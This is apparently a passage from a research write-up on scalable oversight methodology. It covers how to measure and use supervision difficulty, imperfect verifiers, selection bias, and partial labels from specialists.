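Mallen and Belrose found that cheap labels were best for small budgets and expensive labels were best for large ones, so a fixed target error rate would have ruled out the best labels for one or the other. They used simple classification tasks, so the budgets at which the best mix of labels changes will be different for other tasks.

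Using a single number also requires deciding how harmful each kind of error is. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model reached a reward of 0.896 when the checker rejected 50% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, and 0.878 with the two rates swapped. The paper warns against concluding that false acceptances are generally worse, because swapping the rates also changes the checker's overall accuracy unless half the answers are right.

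Researchers should publish error rates, checking times and evidence conditions separately, because a developer can use them to calculate a cost per label for any target and budget, but cannot recover them from the cost alone.

### If the two difficulties mostly coincide

Measuring supervision difficulty may add little if the questions that are hard to solve are nearly always the ones that are hard to check. In the example, the two difficulties have a correlation of 0.41, but 280 of the 1,000 questions are hard in one way and easy in the other. If only 20 of the 600 easy-to-solve questions were hard to check, 2.9% of the labels in a training set of all 600 would be wrong, and sorting the questions by supervision difficulty would hardly be worth the effort.

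How closely supervision difficulty tracks solving difficulty may depend on the kind of error. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, only false rejections rose consistently with solving difficulty, so a researcher mainly worried about false acceptances can't assume easy problems are safe. A pilot study with 100 questions would give a rough estimate of the correlation before anyone runs the full protocol.

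### Selecting questions by overseers' verdicts

Sorting questions by past verdicts makes the easy group look better than it is, because some hard-to-check questions get into it by luck. Suppose a question counts as easy to check if three overseers all judge it correctly, and that their errors are independent. About 123 of the 360 hard-to-check questions (34%) would pass this test, along with about 602 of the 640 easy-to-check questions. New overseers would then mislabel 6.8% of the selected questions, rather than the 2% expected if all of them were easy to check. Requiring eight correct verdicts lowers this to 3.0% but also excludes about 95 questions that are easy to check.

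Using the same three verdicts as training labels would be worse. They are all correct, because the researcher kept only questions where the verdicts matched the reference labels. A developer without reference labels could not select questions this way, so the study would overstate how effective training on easy questions is in practice. The training labels therefore have to come from new judgments.

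Dividing questions by difficulty can also divide them by subject. If most of the easy-to-check questions are calculations and most of the hard-to-check ones are about history, a model trained on the easy-to-check questions may fail on the others because it had little training on history. Researchers can reduce this problem by selecting the same number of easy-to-check and hard-to-check questions from each subject.

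### How long a division lasts

Better solvers can make a question harder to supervise, because their wrong answers tend to be more convincing. A question that passed the limits with last year's solvers might not pass now. Better overseers can make a question easier to supervise. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limitation, because a question's difficulty for models changes as models improve.

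Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers have measured almost all error rates of automatic checkers on fixed sets of answers, but a model's answers change as it trains. They cite a model for scoring solution steps that became less accurate as training went on.

A division by supervision difficulty should therefore name the solvers and overseers it applies to. Researchers can keep a fixed sample of questions, collect answers from each new solver and repeat the measurement. Divisions will last longer when checking an answer depends less on who produced it. An overseer can check two prime factors by multiplying them, equally well whichever solver found them, while a reader's judgment of an argument depends heavily on how well the solver writes.

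### Questions nobody can label

Researchers can test a model only on questions that somebody can label. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, which are almost impossible to label reliably, however much effort people put in. The protocol has the same limitation. It can make questions hard by using overseers who know less than the people who set the reference labels, but an expert has still answered every question. Questions that experts can answer may differ from the rest, for example because a decisive experiment is possible.

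Partial labels can extend the range somewhat. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that no single specialist can answer. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it is not a heart disease. For each question, the experimenter picks one option at random and asks the specialist responsible for that option whether it is right. The specialist usually rules it out.

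A model that gives a wrong answer can still avoid the excluded option by luck. With four options, this happens two times out of three, because two of the three wrong options remain. If the model avoids the excluded option in a share q of the questions and there are K options, its accuracy is

(K − 1) · q − (K − 2).

A model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time on four-option questions is therefore right 70% of the time. Partial labels contain less information than full ones, so at this accuracy the experimenter needs about 3.9 times as many for an equally precise estimate. The method requires the right answer to be among the options and each specialist to judge one option reliably. Yin and colleagues can therefore score a model on questions that no single person can answer, but not on questions where the specialists are wrong about their own fields.
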